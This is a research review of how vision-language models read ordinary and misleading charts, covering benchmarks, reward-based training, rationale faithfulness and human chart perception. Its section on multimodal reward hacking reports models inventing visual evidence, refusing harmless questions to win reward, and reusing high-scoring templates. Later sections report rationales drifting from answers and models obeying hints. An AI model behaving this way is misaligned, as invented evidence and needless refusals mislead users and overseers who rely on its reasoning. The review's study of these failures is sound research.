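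A second experiment supports their conclusion. When the researchers supplied the correct coordinates as text, LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision improved substantially, so the calculations that followed were mostly sound. InternVL3, which already extracted coordinates well, changed little. But on plots with 16 to 128 points, where the questions concerned correlations, clusters, outliers and the shape of a trend, supplying the coordinates made the models less accurate. These questions are about the overall pattern, which is hard to recover from a long list of numbers.

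If the handoff is the weak point, rewarding correct answers could improve a model's readings without improving its vision, by reinforcing the attempts in which the language model picks up the right position. This fits with the large gains that Ye and colleagues got from reinforcement learning on coordinate plots. Tartaglini and colleagues instead tried supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, which raised accuracy from 54–67% to 78–86%. That is still well short of perfect, even though the plots were very simple.

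Stronger models also fail mostly on the visual steps. *ChartMuseum* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 errors each from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only 6% of Claude's errors and 2% of Gemini's involved mistakes in arithmetic, text extraction or understanding the question. The sample left out questions that a model could answer almost entirely from text, which lowers these shares somewhat. But Gemini also answered only 53.3% of the visual questions correctly, compared with 87.8% of the text questions.

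Surge AI, the company behind *Chartography*, found similar errors in 2026. Models often followed the right curve but misjudged its value, or found the largest flow in a diagram but missed the thinner ones beside it. Some errors came from not knowing a professional convention. In one engineering task, a pipe's flow was below the range plotted on the chart. Standard practice is to use the lowest plotted value, but most models extended the curve. More reasoning did not reliably help, because the model often carried its first misreading through to the end. The result could still look persuasive because most of the steps were correct.

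### Scores of the newest models

ChartQA no longer separates strong models, and it never demanded much visual reading. Tang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet copy out the text printed on each ChartQA chart and then answer the question without the image. It got 74.1% right this way and 87.4% when it could see the chart. On *ChartMuseum*, whose questions they wrote to require more visual reasoning, it got 15.2% without the image and 61.3% with it.

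Scores on CharXiv are also close to their ceiling. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 88.9% on the reasoning questions without tools and 93.5% with them, according to jc-aiwiki. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.5% and 89.9%, so tools cut the gap between the two models from 8.4 points to 3.6. On *ChartMuseum*, the best model in 2025 reached 63.0%, compared with 93% for people. Surge AI reports that several models have since passed 80%, and that many of the remaining errors on these older benchmarks seem to come from faulty answer keys.

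Models still have plenty of room to improve on *Chartography*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led at launch with 45%, and most other models scored between 10% and 40%. Newer models have come out since, so the best score is probably higher now. Experts set an acceptable range for each question based on how precisely a person can read the chart, rather than using a fixed percentage margin. For a height on a growth chart, that range is 100 to 101 cm.

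These scores don't show how much answer rewards contributed to the newest models. The models in the three training studies are much weaker, scoring at most 41.3% on CharXiv's reasoning questions. Masry and colleagues found that the larger of their two models improved less, so the gains may be even smaller in a frontier model.

The three studies show that what a model learns from answer rewards can carry over to new chart collections, some changes in chart style, and questions that combine several charts. They did not separately test charts with deceptive axes, where a shortcut that usually works would give the misleading answer. They also scored only final answers, not rationales.

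## Whether the stated reasoning matches the chart

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, use a chart question as their central example. A trained model answers correctly and earns a high reward, but supports the answer with visual evidence it made up. They call this reward hacking, which means earning more reward without doing the task better. Invented evidence can mislead anyone who uses the rationale to check the answer, because it makes the answer look better supported than it is.

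### Three kinds of reward hacking

Yao and colleagues describe three kinds of hacking. In decision hacking, a model favours whichever decision earns more reward, for example by refusing to answer harmless questions. In evidence hacking, it mentions visual details it did not rely on. In reward-form hacking, it repeats a template that scores well whatever the question. The chart example is evidence hacking, which a reward based only on the answer does nothing to discourage.

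Most of the experiments do not concern charts. They use safety questions about images, where a model should answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models of four sizes on example responses, then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

- The refusal reward depends only on whether the model answers or refuses. When a question is borderline, refusing earns 2 points and answering earns 0.5.
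- The reference reward adds credit for using words from a reference answer.
- The evidence reward also gives credit for naming things that appear in the image, and deducts points for words found in neither the reference answer nor the list of things in the image.

The refusal reward, called "outcome-only" in the paper, never compares the response with a stored answer, so it is not an answer reward. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged the responses. The table shows the reward hacking rate, the percentage of responses that the judge labelled as hacking, on clearly harmless or clearly risky questions.

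| Reward | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Reference | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Evidence | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Larger models and models trained with a reference answer hacked less. Adding borderline questions raised the hacking rate, from 42.6% to 48.1% for the smallest model under the refusal reward. In a stress test that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, models trained with GRPO had hacking rates of 48–53%, while those trained with a related method called RLOO had rates of 67–68%.

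The evidence reward did slightly worse than the reference reward at every size. Yao and colleagues think this is because a model can earn the credit by listing objects. That is plausible, but each difference is two or three points, which is about as large as its standard error on a test of 320 questions.

They also wanted to know whether training had caused the hacking. For this they define the newly rewarded failure rate, which counts only the responses that earn more than the fine-tuned model's response to the same question:

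$$\text{NRFR} = P(\text{hacking} \mid r_{\text{RL}} > r_{\text{fine-tuned}})$$

This rate was higher than the overall hacking rate in several settings, so the gains in reward were concentrated in hacked responses. But the formula does not account for whether the earlier response was also hacked, so some of these failures may not be new. A direct comparison of responses from before and after reinforcement learning is more convincing. The judge rated 54.9% of the largest model's responses as worse after training with the refusal reward, compared with 26.4% after training with the reference reward.

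These rates are a poor measure of how often responses invent evidence. The judge is told to count needless refusals, generic answers and overly cautious responses as hacking, but not to check whether a response describes the image truthfully.

Charts appear only in two side tests. In one, the smallest model was rewarded for format alone, and its reward rose 4.7-fold while its accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. Rewards that took the answer into account produced more than four times as much accuracy per unit of reward. In the other test, a vision-language model judged whether each response was grounded in the chart, and adding this judgement to the reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. However, the same judge appears to have also measured the result, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy that judge. Yao and colleagues describe their work on chart reasoning as still in progress,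 and their chart example illustrates a possible failure without measuring how often it happens.

### Higher accuracy with less consistent reasoning

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tracked reasoning-answer consistency over the course of training. This measure requires only that the answer match the rationale's conclusion. In one example, the model is asked how many curtains are in a picture. It reasons at length that there is one, then chooses the option for two, which is correct.

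They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is from the same family as the models in the chart studies. A response earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the required format, 0.1 for the format alone, and 0 otherwise. The training set combined 32,000 questions about spatial relations with 15,000 about counting. A second run added 2,100 geometry problems.

The researchers tested the model with ordinary questions and with two kinds of false hint. The first, a false caption, might say that a picture shows five chairs when it shows three. The second, a false opening thought, makes the same kind of claim at the start of the model's own reasoning, which the model then has to continue.

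During training, accuracy rose on ordinary questions and on questions with false hints, but consistency generally fell, even without a hint. The paper plots this decline for five benchmarks rather than giving a single number. Models also became more confident in their answers, so higher confidence did not mean that the rationale was more reliable.

A third run added hints to 40% of the spatial and counting questions. The hints were split equally among true captions, false captions, true opening thoughts and false opening thoughts, so that the model would not learn to distrust every hint. After this training, accuracy on questions with false captions came close to ordinary accuracy. False opening thoughts remained harder to overcome, and consistency still gradually declined.

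Zhao and colleagues then rewarded the model only when its answer was correct and its rationale agreed with that answer, which kept the two aligned. But when they combined this reward with the hints, the model learned to follow the hints instead of judging whether they were true. It did so because following a hint was easier than looking at the image, and half of the hints were true. Repeating a true hint in both the rationale and the answer earned the full reward.

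The study is the closest available evidence on how rewarding correct answers affects a model's stated reasoning, but it doesn't directly support conclusions about charts because its training data covered spatial relations, counting and some geometry. Its results also varied greatly with the random seed, sometimes more than with the choice of training data, so a single run can be misleading.

The study's main limitation is that it measured whether rationales were consistent with the answers, not whether the models read the charts faithfully. The judge, Qwen3-32B, is a text model that was not given the images, so it would rate the earlier home-sales rationale as consistent despite its false claim about the axis. Falling consistency therefore shows that rationales became less useful for explaining the answers, but not that models described images less accurately.

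### Robust answers and better closed models

Zhao and colleagues also tested five open models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. False hints lowered their accuracy substantially. A true caption helped and a meaningless one ("This is an image.") made little difference, so the models were responding to the hint's content and not just to the extra text.

The models whose answers best withstood false hints also gave the rationales least consistent with their answers. Such a model might continue a false opening thought to its false conclusion and then give the correct answer anyway. Other models, such as Vision-R1, were more consistent because they followed the false thought to a wrong answer. A model can therefore score high on consistency because it was misled, or low because it gave a correct answer after a wrong explanation. In the second case, a reader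 who studied the explanation would be misinformed about the chart, while one who read only the answer would not.

The rationale may not have contributed much to these answers. When the researchers replaced it with a short filler thought, accuracy on five spatial benchmarks fell by at most 2.3 percentage points and sometimes rose, by as much as 6.2 points. Accuracy changed more on three general benchmarks.

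Four closed models (OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) lost less accuracy to false hints, and their answers agreed with their rationales much more often. They often detected when a caption contradicted the image, but did not always resolve the conflict well. One reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to fit a misleading caption.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in current open training methods and is not inherent to the task. Their comparison is better evidence that the problem is not inherent than that open training methods cause it. Closed models may differ from the open ones in size, data and much else, so their better results do not identify the cause. The tests also differed, because the researchers could not insert an opening thought into a closed model's reasoning and instead instructed the model to begin with it. They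 also left out replies that were empty or refused to answer. Newer models have since replaced all four models.

### What different tests can detect

Researchers use "faithful" to mean either that a rationale matches the image or that it reflects how the model reached its answer. In this report, "faithful reading" has the first meaning. A rationale can have one property without the other. For example, a model could guess the answer and then describe the chart correctly, or it could misread an axis and accurately report the reading it used.

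The home-sales rationale shows how the available tests differ, because its answer of 16,303 is correct but its description of the axis as starting at 0 is false.

| Test | What the researcher does | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | Compares the rationale's conclusion with the answer | They agree, so the rationale passes |
| Step-by-step scoring | Compares each statement about the chart with the chart | The statement about the axis is false |
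| Corrupting the rationale | Changes 16,303 to 15,303 in the rationale and asks for the answer again | Whether the answer depends on that statement |
| Editing the chart | Changes the height and label of the 2016 bar and starts afresh | Whether the answer depends on the bar, and whether the rationale mentions it |

### Corrupting the visual evidence

Some models can zoom in on part of an image while they reason, so their rationale contains cropped pictures as well as text. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested whether two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, use these cropped pictures. Other teams had trained both models with reinforcement learning.

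In one condition, Liu and colleagues replaced each crop with a region of the picture that barely overlapped it. In the other, they kept the crops and used GPT-4o to add mistakes to the text. They measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three sets of detailed photographs.

| Model and change | V* Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, wrong crops | −1.1 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
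| DeepEyes, wrong text | −13.1 | −13.3 | −9.0 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, wrong crops | −1.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, wrong text | −8.2 | −4.5 | −3.2 |

All the changes from wrong text were statistically significant, but none of the changes from wrong crops were. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignored the visual evidence in their rationales. They attribute this to rewards that encourage zooming in regardless of whether the crop is useful.

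The experiment does not quite establish that the crops were useless. The full picture stayed in view, so a model could still look at the right place. The text also stayed the same when the crops were replaced, so if a model had zoomed in on a bar and written down "16,303", it still had the number. One would then expect replacing the crop to have only a small effect, even if the model had needed it to read the bar.

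A separate check, in which GPT-4o had to answer the question from the crops alone, supports their conclusion more directly. On V* Bench, GPT-4o succeeded for 59.4% of DeepEyes's rationales and 41.0% of Pixel-Reasoner's. So many crops did not show enough to answer the question, even though a reader would naturally take them as the basis for the answer. When Liu and colleagues trained a model with an added reward for crops that did show enough, wrong crops lowered its accuracy on V* Bench by 3.7 points, a small but significant effect.

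### Changing the image itself

If an answer depends on what an image shows, changing the relevant part should change the answer. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, applied this idea while training Qwen3-VL-8B on multiple-choice questions about videos. The model was rewarded almost entirely for correct answers. At intervals, Xu shuffled the video frames and counted how many answers stayed the same.

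For the first 16 training steps, about 75–78% of answers were unchanged. The share rose sharply over roughly the next eight steps and settled at about 91%. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same path. Xu interprets the rise as the point when the model stopped using the visual input and began to rely on shortcuts.

A model may also give the same answer with and without shuffling more often because it has become better at questions that do not depend on the order of events. Shuffling leaves each frame intact, so the model can still answer these questions correctly. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem with their coordinate plots, because moving a point changed the correct answer.

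Xu also tried penalizing correct answers that did not change after the shuffling. With the strongest penalty, the share of unchanged answers fell to 48%, but accuracy fell from 82% to 55%. Xu argues that shortcuts had inflated the earlier accuracy. The penalty may also have discouraged correct answers that needed only one frame. It worked much better when Xu introduced it before the sharp rise than afterwards, which suggests that this kind of behavior is easier to prevent than to undo.

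Xu's test looks only at the answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) connects such changes to the rationale. The researchers removed one object from a photograph, such as a backpack, and asked the same question about both versions. They then measured how far the model's answer probabilities moved and checked whether its explanations mentioned the object. If $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the probabilities of answer $k$ before and after the edit, the shift is

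$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

For example, if the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and that of "no" rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the shift is 0.3. If explanations reflect what drives the answers, they should mention the removed object more often when the shift is large.

The correlation between shifts and mentions was positive but weak. Across eight open models, it averaged 0.20 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other when the model reasoned before answering, and 0.30 and 0.26 when it answered first and explained afterwards. The higher averages for later explanations are surprising, because reasoning can influence the answer only if it comes first. The object that matters may be easier to pick out once the answer has been given.

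Almost every model scored between 0.86 and 0.96 on a simpler yes-or-no version of the test. A model failed an item only if its preferred answer changed and its explanation did not mention the object. A high score is therefore weak evidence of honest reasoning, because even a model that never mentions the object scores 0.95 if only 5% of its answers change.

These experiments used prompted explanations and did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning. The paper also summarises earlier work by Balasubramanian and colleagues, who planted visual and textual cues and found that models trained with reinforcement learning tended to be more faithful than others. This result and the decline that Zhao and colleagues found can both be true, because the two studies measured different things. A model can become more likely to mention a cue while its final answers agree less often with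 its reasoning.

Charts would suit this kind of test well because a researcher who draws one from data can change one bar or one axis and leave everything else exactly as it was. Removing an object from a photograph requires an image editor that may leave traces, and people who checked 141 of the edited examples found the edit or its description wrong in about 12%. A mention alone proves little, though, because a rationale can mention an axis and still misstate where it starts.

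### Scoring the rationale step by step

To find false statements, someone has to compare the rationale with the image. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, divide each rationale into perception steps, which describe the image, and reasoning steps, which draw conclusions from those descriptions. "The 2016 bar reaches 16,303" is a perception step, while "so 2016 had more sales" is a reasoning step. A vision-language model first describes the image for itself, then labels each step and marks perception steps as faithful or unfaithful. The unfaithful perception rate is

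$$\text{UPR} = \frac{\text{unfaithful perception steps}}{\text{all perception steps}}$$

Comparing the stated reasoning with the chart is a closer test of faithful reading than a consistency check. It also shows where an error began, which matters because a misread bar needs a different remedy from faulty arithmetic.

Uppaal and colleagues applied the measure to models with 7 billion parameters that other teams had trained to reason. On MMVP, a test of visual perception, ThinkLite-VL had an unfaithful perception rate of 8.4% and answered only 35.0% of questions correctly. A low rate for single steps can still mean that many rationales contain an error. If a rationale has ten perception steps and each has an independent 8.4% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

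$$1 - (1 - 0.084)^{10} \approx 58\%$$

The researchers then used a second model to detect unfaithful steps and had ThinkLite-VL rewrite them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the detector, the rate of unfaithful steps fell to 1.7% and accuracy rose to 39.7%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the rate fell to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped to 32.0%, so better descriptions do not always lead to better answers. The main experiments compare trained models with and without these corrections, so they do not show whether reinforcement learning itself raised or lowered the rate.

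### Whether a model can judge a rationale

Most of these results depend on a language model as judge, and how far it can be trusted depends on the task. Checking consistency is relatively easy. Zhao and colleagues had three people label each of 600 responses from two models, and the judge agreed with the majority in 91.8% of cases.

Most of the judge's errors were false alarms, though. It flagged 41 of the 425 responses that people considered consistent, or about 10%, and missed only 8 of the 175 that they considered inconsistent. Even a perfectly consistent model might therefore appear inconsistent about one time in ten. False alarms could account for a sizeable part of the 10–15% of responses that the study found to be correct but inconsistent when captions were false. They are less likely to explain the decline during training, because a constant error rate does not produce a trend. But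 people checked only responses from finished models, so their checks can't rule out that the judge's error rate changed during training.

Judging whether a description matches an image is harder. Uppaal and colleagues compared several judges with two human annotators on 300 samples, using a correlation where 1 is perfect agreement. The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 0.93 for separating perception steps from reasoning steps, but only 0.69 for judging whether the perception steps were faithful. Asking it to explain its decisions lowered that figure to 0.65. An older open model, LLaVA-NeXT, scored 0.45.

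When Uppaal and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a detector of unfaithful steps, it scored 97.8 out of 100 on F1, a standard accuracy measure. But the labels used to score it came from Claude 4 Sonnet, a closely related model. The two models could share visual blind spots and make the same mistakes, so their agreement is not a substitute for agreement with people.

A judge of chart rationales would have the same difficulty, because it has to read the chart correctly to detect that another model has misread it. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only about half of the visual questions in *ChartMuseum* right, so a judge of similar ability would miss many errors and might reject some correct readings. Newer models would do better, but the most reliable solution is to avoid the visual judgement. If researchers have the data behind a chart, the judge only needs to find the stated values in the rationale,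 and a program can compare them with the true ones.

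## How people misread charts, and how this is tested

People make systematic errors with charts too, even when every printed number is correct. Some come from the limits of human vision, and others from designs that exaggerate or reverse what the data show. Researchers measured both kinds of error long before anyone tested a model on a chart, and now give models some of the tests they wrote for people.

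### Position, length, angle and area

A chart shows numbers as positions, lengths, angles, areas or shades, which the reader has to turn back into numbers. Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, proposed that people do this most accurately with positions along a shared scale. They ranked positions on separate but identical scales next, followed by length, direction and angle, then area, then volume and curvature, and finally shading and colour saturation.

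They tested part of this ranking by showing 51 people 50 bar charts and asking them to judge, quickly and by eye, what percentage one marked piece was of another. People could compare the positions of the tops when both pieces stood on the same baseline, but had to compare lengths when the pieces were segments stacked at different heights. Their average errors were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large when they compared lengths. A second experiment compared pie charts, where people mainly judge angles, with bar charts of the same numbers. Errors were about twice as large on the pie charts, and the pie charts gave better results for only three of the 40 ratios. People with technical training did no better than people without it.

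These experiments did not cover area. Cleveland and McGill ranked it below length because of earlier research on how people perceive physical magnitudes. That research found that perceived size $p$ depends on actual size $a$ roughly as

$$p = k\,a^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is close to 1 for length, smaller for area and smaller again for volume. If $\alpha$ were 0.8 for area, a circle with twice the area of another would look only about 1.7 times as large. *An experiment in graphical perception* later tested area directly and found that people judged it less accurately than position, length, angle or slope.

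A scale helps because of Weber's law, which holds that the smallest difference people can detect is a fixed proportion of the size of what they are looking at. Bars of 90 and 92 units differ by only about 2%, so it is hard to see which is longer if they are separated and not aligned. If each bar sits inside a frame 100 units tall, the empty spaces above them measure 10 and 8 units, a 25% difference that is much easier to see.

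The two home-sales bars differ by about 5% on an axis that starts at zero. Starting the axis at 15,000 makes the difference obvious because it removes 15,000 from each bar, leaving heights of 509 and 1,303. The tops still line up with the right numbers on the axis, so readers can recover both values from the positions of the tops, but they get a false ratio if they compare the lengths of the bars.

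### The lie factor

Edward Tufte, a statistician known for his books on the design of charts, argued for what he called graphical integrity. Ritchie, Wigdor and Chevalier (2019), in *A Lie Reveals the Truth*, describe this as the idea that visual proportions should match the true ones. Tufte's lie factor measures how far a chart departs from it:

$$\text{lie factor} = \frac{\text{percentage change shown in the graphic}}{\text{percentage change in the data}}$$

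On the deceptive home-sales chart, the bars grow by 156% and the sales by 5.1%:

$$\frac{(1{,}303-509)/509}{(16{,}303-15{,}509)/15{,}509} \approx \frac{1.56}{0.051} \approx 30$$

A faithful chart has a lie factor of 1. For a bar chart whose first value is $a$ and whose axis starts at $t$, the change in the data cancels out and the factor is $a/(a-t)$. The factor therefore grows as the start of the axis gets closer to the top of the first bar. It would be 2.8 if the home-sales axis started at 10,000 and 142 if it started at 15,400.

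Factors as high as 30 occur in practice. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) reproduces a Fox News bar chart in which one bar is about six times as tall as the other, although the tax rate it represents is only 1.13 times as high.

The lie factor measures distortion in the drawing, which can differ from the distortion a reader perceives. Suppose a designer draws a circle for each number and makes its radius, instead of its area, proportional to the number. Doubling the number then quadruples the area, so the circle grows by 300% when the data grow by 100%, and the lie factor is 3. But people tend to underestimate differences in area, so the circle will probably look less than four times as large. Researchers need experiments to measure how much a distorted chart changes what people think.

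### Experiments with deceptive charts

In *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations*, Pandey, Rall and colleagues (2015) created four deceptive charts from common distortions. Some distortions, such as a truncated axis or a circle with the wrong area, exaggerate or understate the message. An upside-down axis reverses it, so a rise looks like a fall. Participants answered a question about either a deceptive chart or an honest one, and those who saw a deceptive chart were more likely to misinterpret the data. Ezera (2016), writing for the chart-software company Infogram, reports 330 participants and calls the effects rather large.

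Charts in newspapers and reports usually come with text, which might correct a false impression. O'Brien tested this by placing an accurate paragraph beside each chart. Half of the 256 participants saw honest charts and half saw deceptive ones. Those who saw the truncated home-sales chart still rated the increase as larger than those who saw the honest version (p < 0.001). An upside-down line chart of the share of Americans without health insurance also changed people's answers (p ≈ 0.01). Circles with exaggerated areas had no clear effect (p ≈ 0.14).

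Most readers said they had used the paragraph. When O'Brien asked roughly 90 of them where they had found their answer for the bar chart, 32% named the text and 37% named both the text and the chart. O'Brien also concludes that some age and education groups were more easily misled than others. The evidence for this is weak because it rests on finding a significant effect in some groups and not in others. A small group can fail to show a significant effect even if its members are just as easily misled.

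Lauer and O'Brien followed this with a study of how 329 people read bar, line, pie and bubble charts. The deceptive designs changed people's interpretations of all four types. Exaggerated titles and previous coursework in data visualization made no difference to the answers. Tonglet and colleagues reuse four of Lauer and O'Brien's chart pairs, which people rated from 1 to 6. Two pairs involve truncated axes, one involves bubbles whose sizes do not match their labels, and one involves a three-dimensional pie. Both charts in a pair show the same data, so their average ratings should be the same if the design has no influence.

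### Correct values and a false impression

Correll and colleagues ran three online experiments to test whether a truncated axis misleads people only if they overlook where it starts. In the first, 40 people each rated 48 simple charts on a five-point scale for how different the values were or how quickly they were changing. The axis started at 0, 25 or 50%. Starting it at 25% instead of zero raised the average rating by 0.36 points. This effect did not differ significantly between bar and line charts.

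The second experiment, with 32 people, tested designs that draw attention to the truncation. One put a break in the axis and the bars, and another faded the bottoms of the bars to suggest that they continued below the chart. Neither reliably reduced the ratings. An experiment this small could have missed a modest benefit, but the designs clearly did not remove the effect.

In the third experiment, 25 people had to type in the values of the first and last bars before giving a rating. More truncation did not make their estimates of the change less accurate, but it did raise their ratings. Someone can therefore read both numbers correctly and still get an exaggerated impression.

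Teaching people about truncation does not solve the problem either. In *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers*, Yang, Restrepo and Stanley (2019) ran five studies in which people judged the size of differences on bar charts. Across the studies, 83.5% of participants judged the differences to be larger when the axis was truncated. If truncation had no influence, only about half would have done so by chance. The effect persisted after the researchers explained how truncation works.

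These ratings are harder to interpret because they have no correct answer. Correll and colleagues point out that the data alone don't determine whether a change is large or important. A reader might even reason that a designer who zooms in on a difference has a good reason to think it matters. But the ratings still show that the designer can change a reader's opinion of the same data.

### When truncation is misleading

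Darrell Huff's *How to Lie with Statistics* (1954) recommends starting every chart of positive values at zero. Huff wrote of truncated charts that "nothing has been falsified—except the impression that it gives." Others apply the rule only to bar charts, because a bar's length represents its value. Alberto Cairo, a writer on data visualization, takes this view because line charts represent values by position and angle. Tufte likewise advised that charts of change over time should normally show the range of the data, even if that leaves out zero.

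A zero baseline can hide a change that matters. If a patient's temperature rises from 37 °C to 40 °C, a high fever, the line on a chart that starts at zero rises by only 8% of its height. Correll and colleagues cite a global temperature chart that *National Review* shared. Its axis started at 0 °F, which made the warming trend almost invisible.

The lie factor cannot settle such cases, because zero is arbitrary on the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. A rise from 50 °F to 52 °F is a 4% increase, but the same rise in Celsius, from 10 °C to 11.1 °C, is an 11% increase. Percentage changes are meaningful only when zero means none of the thing being measured, as it does for home sales.

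There is therefore a strong case for letting line charts omit zero when zero is arbitrary or small changes matter. The argument that truncation exaggerates only bars is weaker, since Correll and colleagues found much the same effect with lines. They conclude that no choice of axis is neutral and that designers have to decide how large a change should look.

Whether truncation causes an error also depends on the question. In *To Cut or Not To Cut*, Long and Kay (2024) asked 122 people about bar charts of a company's monthly profits in two years. People who compared the gaps between pairs of bars did equally well with and without truncation. This makes sense because truncation stretches every gap on a chart by the same factor, so the larger gap stays larger.

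Percentage changes behave differently. Suppose March profits rose from 80 to 96 and June profits from 60 to 69. The table shows how much taller the second bar looks than the first.

| Axis starts at | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 15% |
| 30 | 32% | 30% |
| 50 | 53% | 90% |

March had the larger percentage increase, and it still looks larger when the axis starts at 30. When the axis starts at 50, June's increase looks larger. Long and Kay found that truncation that reverses the order like this lowered the chance of a correct comparison by about 12.5 percentage points. Milder truncation that kept the order did not detectably lower it.

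Long and Kay asked participants for comparisons and numerical estimates, while participants in the earlier experiments reported their impressions, so the results do not contradict each other. A reader of the deceptive home-sales chart can work out that sales rose by about 800 and still have the impression that they soared.

### Honest charts and false conclusions

People can also mislead others with charts that follow all the usual design rules. Among 9,958 Twitter posts with charts about COVID-19, common design violations were rare, and people misled mainly in other ways. Many posts drew false conclusions from data that the chart showed accurately. For example, someone could share the accurate version of the home-sales chart and credit a new tax policy for the rise, although two years of sales figures cannot show what caused it. Correcting the axis would not fix this error, and a question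 that asks only for the values on the chart would not reveal it.

### VLAT, CALVI and CHARTOM

A visualization literacy test is a standard set of questions that measures how well people read charts. The Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT), which Lee, Kim and Kwon published in 2017, has 53 multiple-choice questions about 12 ordinary charts of real data. These include bubble charts and treemaps, which represent numbers by the areas of nested rectangles. None of the charts is meant to mislead, so a good score does not show that a person can read a deceptive one correctly.

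Ge, Cui and Kay published CALVI in 2023 to address this gap. It has 45 questions about misleading charts and 15 about ordinary ones, all with invented data. Besides charts with truncated or inverted axes, it includes charts that show only a convenient part of the data. A person who notices the omission should conclude that the question can't be answered from the chart. CALVI therefore tests some of the reasoning people need to read a chart that is correctly drawn but incomplete.

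CHARTOM has 56 questions, also about invented data, and pairs each with an ordinary and a misleading version of the same chart. Some questions are multiple-choice, while others ask for a number or an ordering of items. CHARTOM also includes a second kind of question, which asks how much a chart will mislead other people, so it can be used to test whether a model can predict human errors as well as avoid making them itself.

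Tonglet and colleagues report the average human accuracy on both tests:

| Test | Ordinary charts | Misleading charts |
|---|---|---|
| CALVI | 80% | 39% |
| CHARTOM | 89% | 49% |

Accuracy drops by about 40 percentage points on each test. CHARTOM gives better evidence that the designs cause the errors, because the question and the data stay the same. CALVI uses different questions for its ordinary and misleading items, so some of its gap could come from differences in difficulty.

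Accuracy also varies widely between chart designs, which the averages don't show. On CHARTOM, people answered only 16.1% of questions correctly when a chart had two vertical axes with different scales, but 91.5% when it represented numbers by areas. People judge areas poorly, but they need much less precision to say which circle is larger than to give an exact ratio. An overall score therefore depends on which misleaders a test includes and what it asks about them. Truncated and inverted axes are the most common misleaders in CALVI, so its average mostly reflects how people cope with altered axes.

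### What a literacy score measures

A graph literacy score measures how often a person answers test questions about charts correctly, but not how strongly a chart's design affects that person's impressions. Yang and colleagues found that graph literacy did not predict the size of the truncation effect. In the first experiment by Correll and colleagues, 78% of participants correctly answered a literacy question about a truncated axis, but truncation still raised the group's ratings.

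The score also does not show why a person answered wrongly. They may have chosen the trap answer, misunderstood the question or guessed. CHARTOM's paired charts help separate these cases if researchers also count how often people choose the trap answer.

Test conditions also differ from everyday reading. A test question directs attention to a particular part of the chart, whereas someone scrolling past a post may notice only that one bar is much taller than another. Test takers can also examine the chart, while someone who asks a model about a chart may read only its answer. If they do, skill at reading axes will not help them notice that the model has misread the chart.

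## How models read misleading charts

Deceptive chart designs lower the accuracy of vision-language models about as much as they lower people's. Newer models are misled less often, but in 2026 one of the strongest models tested still chose the wrong answer suggested by the design on about a fifth of the questions about one set of misleading charts. The findings are most consistent for upside-down axes, which lead many models to report a rise as a fall.

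### The models of 2023 and 2024

Tonglet and colleagues tested 19 models on 143 misleading charts, the misleading items from CALVI and CHARTOM plus 42 real-world charts. On average, the models answered 26.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 25.6% expected from guessing. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 39.9%. On 124 ordinary charts, the models' average accuracy was about 24 percentage points higher.

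On CHARTOM's paired charts, the models' average fell from 48% to 22%, while people's fell from 89% to 49%. GPT-4o's score fell by 41 points, close to the 40-point drop for people.

On the multiple-choice questions about misleading charts, ten of the 19 models scored no higher than the 31.3% expected from guessing, but they were not necessarily guessing. InternVL2.5-2B, a small open model, scored 19.1%, compared with 56.2% on ordinary charts. Random guessing would be unlikely to produce a score that low, so the misleading designs were probably drawing the model towards particular wrong answers.

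The models did better on the real-life charts (34.7%) than on the invented data in CALVI (24%) and CHARTOM (22%). Memory may be part of the reason. Tonglet and colleagues found 22 real-life questions that someone could answer from general knowledge, and GPT-4o got 77% of them right with the chart and 50% without it. Memory is little help with a chart of last month's sales, so the score on real-life charts may overstate how well a model would handle new data.

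In a second experiment, the models rated the same four pairs of charts that people had rated in Lauer and O'Brien's study. They gave higher ratings when the axis was truncated, both for bars (p = 0.007) and for lines (p = 0.006), and the average shift was similar to people's. Bubbles of the wrong size and a three-dimensional pie did not significantly change the ratings. Each design had only one pair of charts, so these results are only a first indication, as the researchers acknowledge.

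### Does skill with ordinary charts carry over?

Tonglet and colleagues argue that improving models' performance on ChartQA is unlikely to make them robust to misleading charts. They note that the two best models on CALVI's misleading items ranked second and third from the bottom on ChartQA. If they are right, training on chart answers could raise benchmark scores without making models better at reading misleading charts.

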